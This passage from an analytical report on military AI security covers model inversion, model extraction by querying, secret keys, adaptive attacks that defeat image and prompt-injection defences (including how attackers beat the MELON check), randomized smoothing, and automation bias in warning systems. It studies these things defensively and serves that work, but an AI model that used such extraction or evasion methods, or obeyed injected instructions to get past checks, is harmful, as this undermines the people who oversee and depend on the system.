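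A trained model can leak its data as well. In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses the model to reconstruct images resembling its training images. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that models which better resist manipulated inputs tend to be more vulnerable to this attack. Some defences had seemed to be exceptions, but much less so once the researchers adapted the attack to each one. Measures of robustness then predicted the results for defences outside the original analysis with a fit of 0.74, where 1 is perfect. An owner who hardens a model against altered photographs may therefore make the secret photographs it was trained on easier to reconstruct.

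Many systems turn a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold, for example by reporting a launcher whenever the score is above 0.5. The owner can change the threshold in seconds, but an attacker who can query the system can find it almost as quickly. If the threshold is one of 100 values, seven well-chosen queries are enough, because each one halves the possibilities. Keeping the threshold secret also doesn't stop a strong attack, since a disguise that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.05 works whether the threshold is 0.3 or 0.7.

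The system could make a new random choice each time it runs, such as which of several models to use or how to crop the picture. Carlini and colleagues accept this choice as a proper secret because it doesn't exist until the system runs, and the next run replaces it. They reject a random number that the developer picks once and adds to every answer, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the answers with what the model should have produced.

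Fresh randomness meets the conditions on secrecy and replacement, but against an attacker who knows everything else, it helps only if no single input can beat most of the possible choices. Suppose a system picks one of five detectors at random for each photograph. An attacker who knows all five can look for a pattern that fools as many as possible. If it finds one that fools four, the attack works 80 per cent of the time, even though the attacker doesn't know which detector the system picked.

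**A key built into the model.** Some researchers have tried to give neural networks a cryptographic key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) describes a classifier that first transforms each picture using a secret key. The method is public, but an attacker without the key cannot calculate how a change to the picture will affect the classifier's answer. The transformed picture must also stay hidden, because an attacker who could see it could easily discover the key or train a network to imitate the transformation.

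*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a similar design, in which the model learns from pictures transformed with one key. Changing the key therefore requires retraining the model. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) proposes a lighter method, in which software monitors the numbers inside the network and treats unusual values as a sign of attack. The key determines which numbers it monitors and which ranges it allows. Different keys stopped different attacks, so the choice of key affects how well the defence works.

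*Sitatapatra* (2019) deals most directly with captured equipment. It puts different keys into different copies of a network. An enemy who captures one copy can still learn to fool it by studying its inputs and outputs, but the resulting attacks no longer work on copies with other keys. The paper describes individual keys as impractical for devices that sell for a few dollars, but a military with expensive drones might accept the cost. The military would still need testers who know the design to attack one copy and check whether the same attacks work on others, because natural differences between models often don't prevent this.

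Cryptographers have designed undetectable backdoors for some models. These backdoors have a proper key and stay hidden even if everyone knows the method, but the attacker holds the key rather than the defender.

### Copying a model by querying it

An enemy may be able to copy a model without stealing the file. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs, records the outputs and uses them to build a copy. In the earlier example of a simple model that adds up 1,000 weighted inputs, suppose the system reveals the total. If the attacker sets one input to 1 and the rest to 0, the total is the weight of that input. Repeating this for each input gives the attacker the entire model after 1,000 queries.

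Hiding the total and showing only the label, "launcher" or "truck", slows extraction but doesn't prevent it. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and queries the point halfway between them. The answer shows which half contains the boundary between the labels, and the attacker then queries the midpoint of that half. Twenty steps locate a point on the boundary to within about a millionth of the original distance. About 1,000 boundary points are enough to work out the weights, apart from a common scale that doesn't affect the labels. The attack takes about 20,000 queries, which a computer could send to an online service within hours.

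A large neural network has far too many weights for this method. The attacker instead trains a new network to give the same answers as the original. The copy will be imperfect, but it only needs to be similar enough that attacks on it also work on the original.

A military can keep outsiders from querying a system on a closed network, but it cannot stop the enemy from showing things to the system's sensors. If B moves a decoy into the open and A's aircraft change course, B learns something about how A's system classifies decoys. Such queries are slow, expensive and hard to interpret, because people and other systems also influence A's reaction. They could reveal a threshold or confirm that a disguise works, but they could not supply the thousands of clean answers needed for extraction.

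If outsiders can query the system, its owner can limit the number of queries or add random noise to the scores. Noise is weak protection because an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. If the noise is typically 0.1, the average of 100 answers has an error of only about 0.01. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defence that distorts the scores consistently, in a direction that misleads an attacker searching for a successful input. Averaging doesn't remove this distortion, and the defence did better than two others against two adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues' objection to fixed secrets suggests also testing it against an attacker who tries to work out the distortion and subtract it.

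An owner can also try to prove theft afterwards. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020) describes a way to train a model so that anyone who copies it also copies its unusual answers to certain secret inputs. The owner can then test a suspected copy with those inputs. The inputs and settings serve as a secret key, and an attacker who learns them can remove the watermark. But the method is designed for companies that can inspect a rival's product. An enemy state would not let the owner query a copy that it keeps in a laboratory for practising attacks.

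### How defences fare against attackers who know them

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Ordinary testing is a poor substitute for testing with such attacks. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. It has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of failing even once in a million random tests, but an attacker who chooses cases deliberately may go straight to the one that fails.

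*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers, all accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven of them disrupted the calculation that shows an attacker how each pixel affects the classifier's answer. Some included a step, such as rounding, that made the calculation useless. Others added randomness, or passed the picture through so many stages that the calculation gave meaningless results. Pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, but the usual methods could no longer find them.

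Athalye and colleagues replaced the awkward steps with smooth approximations and averaged over the randomness. They completely defeated six of the seven defences, reducing their accuracy to between 0 and 9 per cent, and partly defeated the seventh, which kept 55 per cent accuracy. The most successful of the remaining defences was adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answers. It kept 47 per cent accuracy on small photographs when the attacker could change each colour value by about 3 per cent of its range.

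After this, researchers began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, published in 2020, reports that these tests often missed weaknesses. It describes successful attacks on 13 more defences whose developers had tried to test them adaptively. No single method would have beaten all 13, so surviving a standard set of attacks is not enough reason to trust a defence.

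The new defences developed for language models have the same problem. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some are meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

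The researchers searched for attacks with a program that repeatedly proposed an attack and used the result to improve the next one. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

| How the defence works | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the model's instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Further training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
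| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the check |

Fixed lists of known attacks had made the defences look much stronger, succeeding only 2 per cent of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1 per cent against the defences based on extra wording. On a selection of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

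These figures probably overstate what an enemy could do to a secret military adviser. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and attacks on the separate detectors could use each detector's confidence score as a guide. An enemy outside a closed network would get no such feedback. The results are more relevant to an enemy who has stolen a copy of the adviser, which is the case the owner should prepare for under Kerckhoffs's rule.

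More recent work gives little sign that defences have caught up. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) examines a three-layer defence for language models that search a collection of documents before they answer. An attacker who had read only its specification defeated it without needing a special attack. The defence therefore depended on the secrecy of its design, which Kerckhoffs advised against. As with sensors, adding layers helps only if they fail in different cases. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) treats the overlap between their failures as something to measure, using attackers who know each defence.

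*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes another way tests can mislead. Some newer image classifiers have extra "dummy" labels that serve as traps. A standard testing program looks for the easiest wrong label, finds a dummy and stops. The defender can recognise the dummy label, so the attack does no harm and the model seems robust. An attacker who knows about the trap can aim for a different wrong label.

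Adaptive attacks used to require rare skills, but AI is making them easier. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences without help. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13 per cent of the defences taken from real research, and the later Claude Opus 4 30 per cent. Both models are now well behind the best available. A military can use such models to test its own systems, but an enemy can use them too.

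### Randomized smoothing

A defence that withstands one attack may still fail against another. A few defences, however, come with a mathematical guarantee, and the best known of these is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the strongest possible version of this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The method works by voting. The owner takes a photograph and makes many copies, adding different random noise to each. An ordinary classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the system's answer. The noise follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose typical size is *σ* (sigma). Let *pA* be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and *pB* the probability of the runner-up. No change to the photograph can alter the winner if the size of the change is less than

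*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If *σ* is 0.5, *pA* is 0.99 and *pB* is 0.01, the two positions are 2.326 and −2.326. The radius *R* is then 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual numbers, with each colour value scaled from 0 to 1.

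The guarantee works because noise blurs the difference between two similar photographs. If the attacker shifts the photograph by a distance *d*, its noisy copies shift by *d*/*σ* standard deviations. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst classifier that would fit the observed votes. With only two labels, the winner's share under that classifier falls from *pA* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *d*/*σ*), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. In the example, a shift of 0.5 can reduce the share from 99 per cent to no lower than 91 per cent. A shift of 1.16 can reduce it to 50 per cent, at which point the winner may change.

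This argument makes no assumptions about the classifier, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows its weights, its training data and the value of *σ*. It would limit even a backdoor that inspection cannot find, as long as the trigger were smaller than *R*. The owner does need to keep the noise secret until the system has run. In practice the system can test only a limited number of noisy copies, and an attacker who could predict the noise might design a photograph to win that particular vote. The noise serves as a key, and the system replaces it each time it runs.

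The protected distance is small. A change of size 1.0 can alter one colour value completely, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each on the usual 255-step scale. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has almost 200,000 values, and changing each by 1 per cent of its range gives a change of size 4.4 or so, well outside the radius of 1.16. A printed patch that covers 300 pixels and changes each of their colour values by a third of its range has a size of 10.

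Guaranteeing a larger radius lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49 per cent of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1.0 and 12 per cent at 3.0. The noise needed for the largest radius also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 44 per cent, from 67 per cent with the noise for the smallest. Later methods have improved on these results by removing some of the noise before classification. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the guaranteed radii as typically smaller than changes people cannot see. It adds that adversarial training, the main defence without a guarantee, scales poorly to large models and protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training.

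Smoothing also takes a lot of computing. To be 99.9 per cent sure that *pA* is at least 0.99, the owner needs 688 noisy copies that all receive the same label. Raising *pA* to 0.999 takes about 6,900 copies that all agree, and increases the radius only from 1.16 to 1.55. *LipNeXt* (2026) says smoothing usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per picture. It also notes that some certificates, normally below 0.1 per cent, may be wrong because they depend on sampling. The paper's own method avoids sampling by limiting how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes.

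A certificate guarantees that small changes to the input won't alter the answer, but not that the answer is right. If a classifier mistakes an inflatable launcher for a real one, smoothing can certify the mistake. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certificates and security, explains that the guarantee concerns changes an attacker adds to the input's numbers. Researchers have extended the method to some other changes, such as rotation, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) deals with models that handle both pictures and text. But smoothing was designed for classification, which has a fixed list of labels to vote on. The guarantee doesn't cover forged minutes that persuade an adviser that an opponent will back down, because the forgery is not a small change to a set of numbers.

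### Sharing the adviser with the adversary

If an AI adviser could stay secure even when an enemy had its design, its owner might consider giving the design away. Geist and Lohn call this "radical transparency" and describe it as a highly optimistic possibility. Suppose state A uses an AI to advise its leaders on escalation and gives state B a copy. B could ask how the adviser would react to a naval exercise or the movement of missile launchers, and avoid actions it would treat as an attack. B would also have less reason to imagine the adviser was more aggressive or more capable than it is. Geist and Lohn suggest that wide distribution might make miscalculations "nearly impossible".

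That goes too far, because a copy shows B how the adviser responds to given information, but not what information A has. B also can't easily check that A is using the same version, or that A's leaders will follow its advice. Geist and Lohn apply the idea only to an adviser that has passed demanding tests, including tests by attackers. Judging by the adaptive attacks on language models, today's advisers would probably fail those tests.

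They also raise an objection that would apply even to a perfectly secure adviser. Suppose the adviser scores each provocation from 0 to 100 and recommends a military response at 80 or above. Once B knows this, it can safely carry out any provocation that scores below 80. A's openness has removed the uncertainty that might have kept B more cautious.

A could reply by announcing only that its threshold was drawn at random from between 60 and 100, with every value equally likely, and keeping the drawn value secret. For a provocation *s* in this range, the chance of a response is (*s* − 60)/40. A provocation of 80 has a 50% chance of triggering a response, and one of 59 never does. This follows Kerckhoffs's rule because everything is public except the drawn value, which A can easily replace.

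Suppose B gains *s* points from a provocation of size *s* if A doesn't respond, and loses 100 points if A does. With a known threshold of 80, B chooses 79 and gains 79. With the secret draw, a provocation of 80 gives B an average of 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 100 = −10, and one of 70 gives 27.5. B does best by staying at about 60, where it faces no risk. A fixed threshold of 60 would restrain B just as well, but it would commit A to respond to every provocation of 61, whereas with the draw A would respond to only 2.5 per cent of them.

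A must also draw a new secret threshold for each provocation. If A draws one threshold and keeps it for years, B learns from an unanswered provocation of 70 that the threshold is higher, and can then repeat the same provocation safely. If A draws again each time, every provocation of 70 carries a 25 per cent risk of a response, and there is only a 32 per cent chance that four in a row will go unanswered.

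This only partly answers the objection. B can still do anything that scores up to 59 without risk, and A can lower the bottom of the range only by accepting some chance of a military response to minor incidents. B may also gamble if the prize is large enough. If seizing an island scores 80 and is worth 500 points, B gains 200 on average by trying. A's leaders might refuse to let a random number decide whether they use force, and B might expect this. A could publish an encrypted record of each draw beforehand and reveal the draw later to prove that it hadn't cheated, but this wouldn't oblige anyone to act on the result.

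A secret threshold also gives no protection if B can manipulate the score. With its own copy of the adviser, B can privately try thousands of ways to present an action that deserves an 80 until it finds one that scores 50. It might change the order of its troop movements or the wording of its announcements. Even if A drew the threshold perfectly, it might never respond. Smoothing helps little because these changes to the adviser's input are large. Until an adviser can withstand this kind of search, sharing it would probably help B deceive A more than it would help B understand A.

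### Secrecy as an added layer

Under Kerckhoffs's rule, an owner should not depend on a design staying secret, but need not publish it. The tests of MELON, one of the 12 defences for language models, give a rough idea of how much secrecy helps. MELON runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the material. If the model tries to take the same actions again, the instruction to take them probably came from the material and not from the user. Attackers who knew nothing about this check succeeded 76 per cent of the time. Those who knew how it worked wrote instructions that applied only when the model was not summarising, and succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Secrecy therefore raised the share of failed attacks from 5 to 24 per cent, which is a real benefit but far too small to rely on.

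Secrecy may be worth more to a military than this, because it denies the enemy feedback. An attacker who has never seen the target may also waste time on weaknesses that the real system doesn't have.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because fewer people look for faults. Kerckhoffs complained that French experts were recommending ciphers that a moderately skilled codebreaker could solve within an hour, and he wanted officers to learn codebreaking so that they would stop making such mistakes. Nasr and colleagues similarly think AI developers should tell human testers about every defence in the system. A military can do this without publishing anything, by giving cleared testers the complete design and a working copy to try to break, while keeping the design secret from everyone else.

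The owner also needs a plan for when the secret gets out, and may not know when that happens. An army could notice that a codebook was missing, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

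## When the owner trusts its AI too much

An enemy may alter a military's AI without anyone noticing, and the owner will then rely on it as much as before. An owner can also rely too much on a system that nobody has tampered with, if it was never as good as it seemed.

An owner's trust in a tool is well calibrated when it matches the tool's actual reliability, for example when the owner expects it to be right nine times in ten and it is. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads people to make errors of commission, when they act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

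### High confidence and wrong answers

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental program for recognising targets. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile from an oblique angle, and then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence in its answers was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the people who had given it the wrong training data.

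An analyst who saw 20 of these identifications would expect 18 to be right, but only five would be. Accepting only high-scoring answers would not help much, because the wrong answers had high scores too. No enemy had interfered with the program, but one that discovered the weakness could exploit it, perhaps by parking its missiles in unfamiliar groups.

This is one officer's account of one experimental program, and it doesn't include the number of trials. It shows that confidence and accuracy can differ enormously, but not how often they do in systems that militaries use.

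An owner who can check the answers will soon discover such a large gap. Checking five identifications could be enough, because a system that was right 90 per cent of the time would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting at most one of them right. But the owner of a nuclear warning system has no real attacks to check it against.

### From hype to calibration

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes three stages in how people come to trust a new technology. In the first, hype leads them to expect more of it than it can do, and they check it too little. In the second, the "trust gap", disappointments or accidents have made people wary, but the technology has kept improving and is now better than they think. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles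 that were already mature. In the third, experience brings expectations into line with performance.

Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous for nuclear stability. A state might rely too heavily on an algorithm for early warning, or take more risks in a crisis because it thinks AI surveillance has given it an advantage. In the second stage, a state might ignore an AI that could have exposed a false warning. Even so, a little distrust may be useful in missile detection because it encourages people to check the AI's output.

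Wargames offer some evidence that overconfidence in a technology can affect decisions about nuclear war. Schneider's *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* describes games in which players on the brink of nuclear conflict received a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system. Players were told that the extent and duration of its effects were uncertain, but they routinely overestimated it, which made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely. Those who knew little about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to use it. The weapon was not an AI, and players in a game do not face real retaliation, but leaders with no good options might be tempted to trust an AI in the same way.

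Horowitz nonetheless expects militaries to be cautious. They want their systems to work and test them strictly, and the difficulty of testing AI has already slowed its adoption in the United States. They also want to keep control of their most destructive weapons. In 2022, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. Horowitz adds that states confident in their second-strike forces have less reason to take risks with AI.

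Users also show signs of caution. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a pilot who switched off an AI assistant in a fighter cockpit before it could help. But war can overcome such reluctance. The number of people using the US military's Maven system doubled within months during the war with Iran.

Horowitz's life cycle is a conceptual model, and he acknowledges that some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of hype. The model also assumes that experience brings trust closer to a system's actual reliability, which may not happen if an enemy interferes. Suppose an owner learns over five years that a system is right 95 per cent of the time, and trusts it accordingly. An enemy then corrupts an update, and accuracy on certain targets falls to 40 per cent. The owner's unchanged trust is now far too high for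 those targets.

A good record may make the damage worse. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An enemy therefore has most to gain from corrupting a system that its owner trusts.

### Experiments with AI advice

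*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. The study surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some of its features were hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the recommendation was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the one still in testing.

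People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers in about 20 per cent of the rounds with AI advice. The estimates were 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The differences are modest, and changing an answer is only a mistake if the advice is wrong. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

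In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent. These estimates allow for differences in practice scores, age, sex and background in AI.

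The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of good calibration. This calibration would not protect the cadets against a backdoor, because a model with a backdoor can pass extensive tests.

The researchers also counted how often participants rejected correct advice, and got 44.4 per cent of rounds for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the civilians. These figures probably overstate distrust of AI. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the count includes participants whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had no reason to change it.

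The study has other limits. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, the two surveys were three years apart, and cadets are not experienced commanders. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, so it doesn't show whether cadets would notice an enemy that the AI had missed.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Schneier (2026) summarises in *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a realistic replica of an AI targeting system. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the three researchers, explains the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*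 and stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result is evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests. But the study compares trust in an AI with trust in people, and doesn't show how often the participants would have caught a wrong recommendation. The effect of added detail could also be a weakness, because an enemy who controls a system's output could add false details to make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

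Evidence from real operations is disputed. *Black Box Warfare* mentions reports that many Israeli operators approved suggestions from the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders' rules mattered more than the operators' psychology. Kahn and colleagues also note that an institution can order its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

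Trusting a system too little can be just as deadly. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

### False alarms

Even an accurate warning system can mislead an owner who misunderstands its accuracy. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without one. Suppose too that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000. If the alarm sounds, Bayes' rule gives

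P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 per cent. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, the system would give about 100 false alarms and one real one. A leader who hears that the system is "99 per cent accurate" may think an attack is almost certainly under way, when the alarm is almost certainly false.

A second, independent system with the same accuracy would help. If both gave the alarm, the chance of an attack would be about 91 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent after a single alarm. The circumstances matter just as much. In a crisis with a 10 per cent chance of attack, a single alarm would be right 99 per cent of the time. But if an enemy had raised the rate of false alarms from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the alarm would be right only about 52 per cent of the time. Leaders who did not know about the interference would still believe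 it was right 99 per cent of the time.

The Patriot air defence system faced a similar imbalance between real and false targets in Iraq in 2003. According to a review by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and succeeded against at least eight. But they also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile.

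Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If Patriot had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, its crews would have seen about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. At one in 1,000, they would have seen about 41 false targets, and fewer than a fifth of all targets would have been real.

The Army had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which crews have little time to think. The Patriot system therefore worked largely automatically, and the Army trained its operators to trust the software. That approach didn't suit a sky full of friendly aircraft. A week and a half after the first shootdown, a Patriot shot down another friendly aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

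Automation bias was only part of the problem. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that Patriot batteries had weak links to other air defences. The Board often lacked the data to establish exact causes. It recommended giving operators more control.

One officer's distrust may have prevented a much worse mistake. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko satellite warning system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

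Petrov had independent reasons to doubt the alarm. He expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Horowitz points out that Oko did not use machine learning, but he worries that a future officer might trust an AI too much to question it. A state that trusted its AI completely might also employ fewer watch officers, or none.

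### Misleading silence

A warning system also influences its owner when it gives no alarm. Take the same system in a crisis with a 10 per cent chance of attack. If it is sound, it misses 1 per cent of attacks, and its silence means that

P(attack | silence) = (0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.9) ≈ 0.001.

The remaining risk is about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose an enemy has made the system miss 90 per cent of attacks:

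P(attack | silence) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09.

The remaining risk is about 9 per cent, barely lower than before anyone consulted the system. An owner who believes the risk is 0.1 per cent might recall its bombers to base or keep its missile launchers in their garages, which would make a surprise attack more likely to succeed.

A false alarm attracts attention, so Soviet engineers could look for the cause of the one in 1983. Engineers have no such prompt to investigate a system that wrongly stays silent, because warning systems are silent almost every day. Ordinary tests won't reveal the corruption either if it takes effect only when the enemy uses a particular trigger.

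The owner can allow for this possibility without knowing whether it has happened. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an enemy has corrupted the system in this way. The expected share of missed attacks is then 0.95 × 1 per cent + 0.05 × 90 per cent, or about 5.5 per cent. When the system gives no warning, the risk of an attack is about 0.6 per cent, more than five times the figure for a system known to be sound. But nobody can measure the probability of corruption, and an enemy has good reason to keep it looking small.

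People may be especially bad at noticing what a machine has missed. Horowitz cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which participants monitored a display for certain events. Those with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those with no aid, partly because they overlooked events that the aid had not pointed out. Military personnel might do better, but the West Point experiment did not test this.

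### Data shaped by what leaders expect

An owner can also corrupt its own system by feeding it slanted information. In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services began a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Their officers in Western capitals had to look for signs that the West was preparing a first strike, such as lights on late in government offices or unusual blood drives.

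A computer model in Moscow assessed the balance of power between the Soviet Union and the United States. According to a declassified American intelligence review from 1990, the model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union was safe with a score of at least 60, but by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The model used tens of thousands of weighted factors, so the result could look like a precise measurement, even though people had chosen the factors and their weights.

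The reports from abroad were also biased. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that officers who did not expect an attack still sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them. Suppose officers watch for 200 signs, each of which appears by chance in one week out of ten. They will find about 20 signs a week. If they report only those and not the 180 or so that are absent, their superiors will receive apparent evidence of an attack every week, even if nobody is planning one.

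RYAN made its owner too fearful instead of too complacent. Historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took its warnings, so it isn't clear how close the programme came to causing a war. Better software would not have corrected the bias, because the reports that could have countered it never reached Moscow.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* argues that China faces the opposite danger. Officers may be afraid to give President Xi Jinping bad news and so adjust their reports to match what he expects. If developers train military AI on these reports, its forecasts could make China too confident of winning a war over Taiwan. The Royal Australian Air Force has summarised a similar argument, in which Xi's purges have also removed many experienced commanders and increased the reliance on AI. Schneider suggests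 that authoritarian leaders who distrust their officers may also prefer AI that supports the policies they already want.

Suppose 60 of an army's 100 units are ready for war, but the commanders of 30 others falsely report that theirs are too. The reports then show 90 ready units, and a model trained on them will predict that about 90 per cent of units are ready. If its developers test it on other reports from the same commanders, it will seem accurate, because the test contains the same lies as the training data. The army's leaders may trust the forecast more than they would trust the commanders, although it contains no better information.

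This argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on how authoritarian institutions tend to behave. None of these sources identifies a Chinese system whose forecasts were wrong for this reason. In Chinese military journals, specialists also complain openly about poor data, so at least some of them know about the problem.

Democracies can give their systems bad data too. On the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three sources later told CNN that officials had ignored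 repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

AI's role is less certain. Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed several causes, including overreliance on AI, old satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline makes AI sound like the sole cause. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. However, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) noted in October that the Pentagon had not published its inquiry and that AI's role remained unresolved. The evidence for outdated data is therefore stronger than the evidence that anyone trusted Maven too much. The two causes may be connected, since a recommendation on a current display can make a years-old record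 look recent.

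## When an enemy overrates the AI, and when its owner counts on that

The owner of a military AI can check at least some of its answers, but a rival state usually cannot check any. The rival has to guess from satellites, budgets and official speeches whether the system could find its nuclear weapons. If it overestimates the system, it may take dangerous precautions against a threat that doesn't exist. The owner can in turn overestimate the rival's fear and press demands on that assumption.

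### Hitting a mobile launcher

An attacker who doesn't know where a mobile launcher is can only bombard its whole patrol area with nuclear weapons, which is practical only if intelligence has already narrowed the area. Cold War plans for attacking Soviet launchers combined bombardment with what analysts had learned about how the launchers usually operated.

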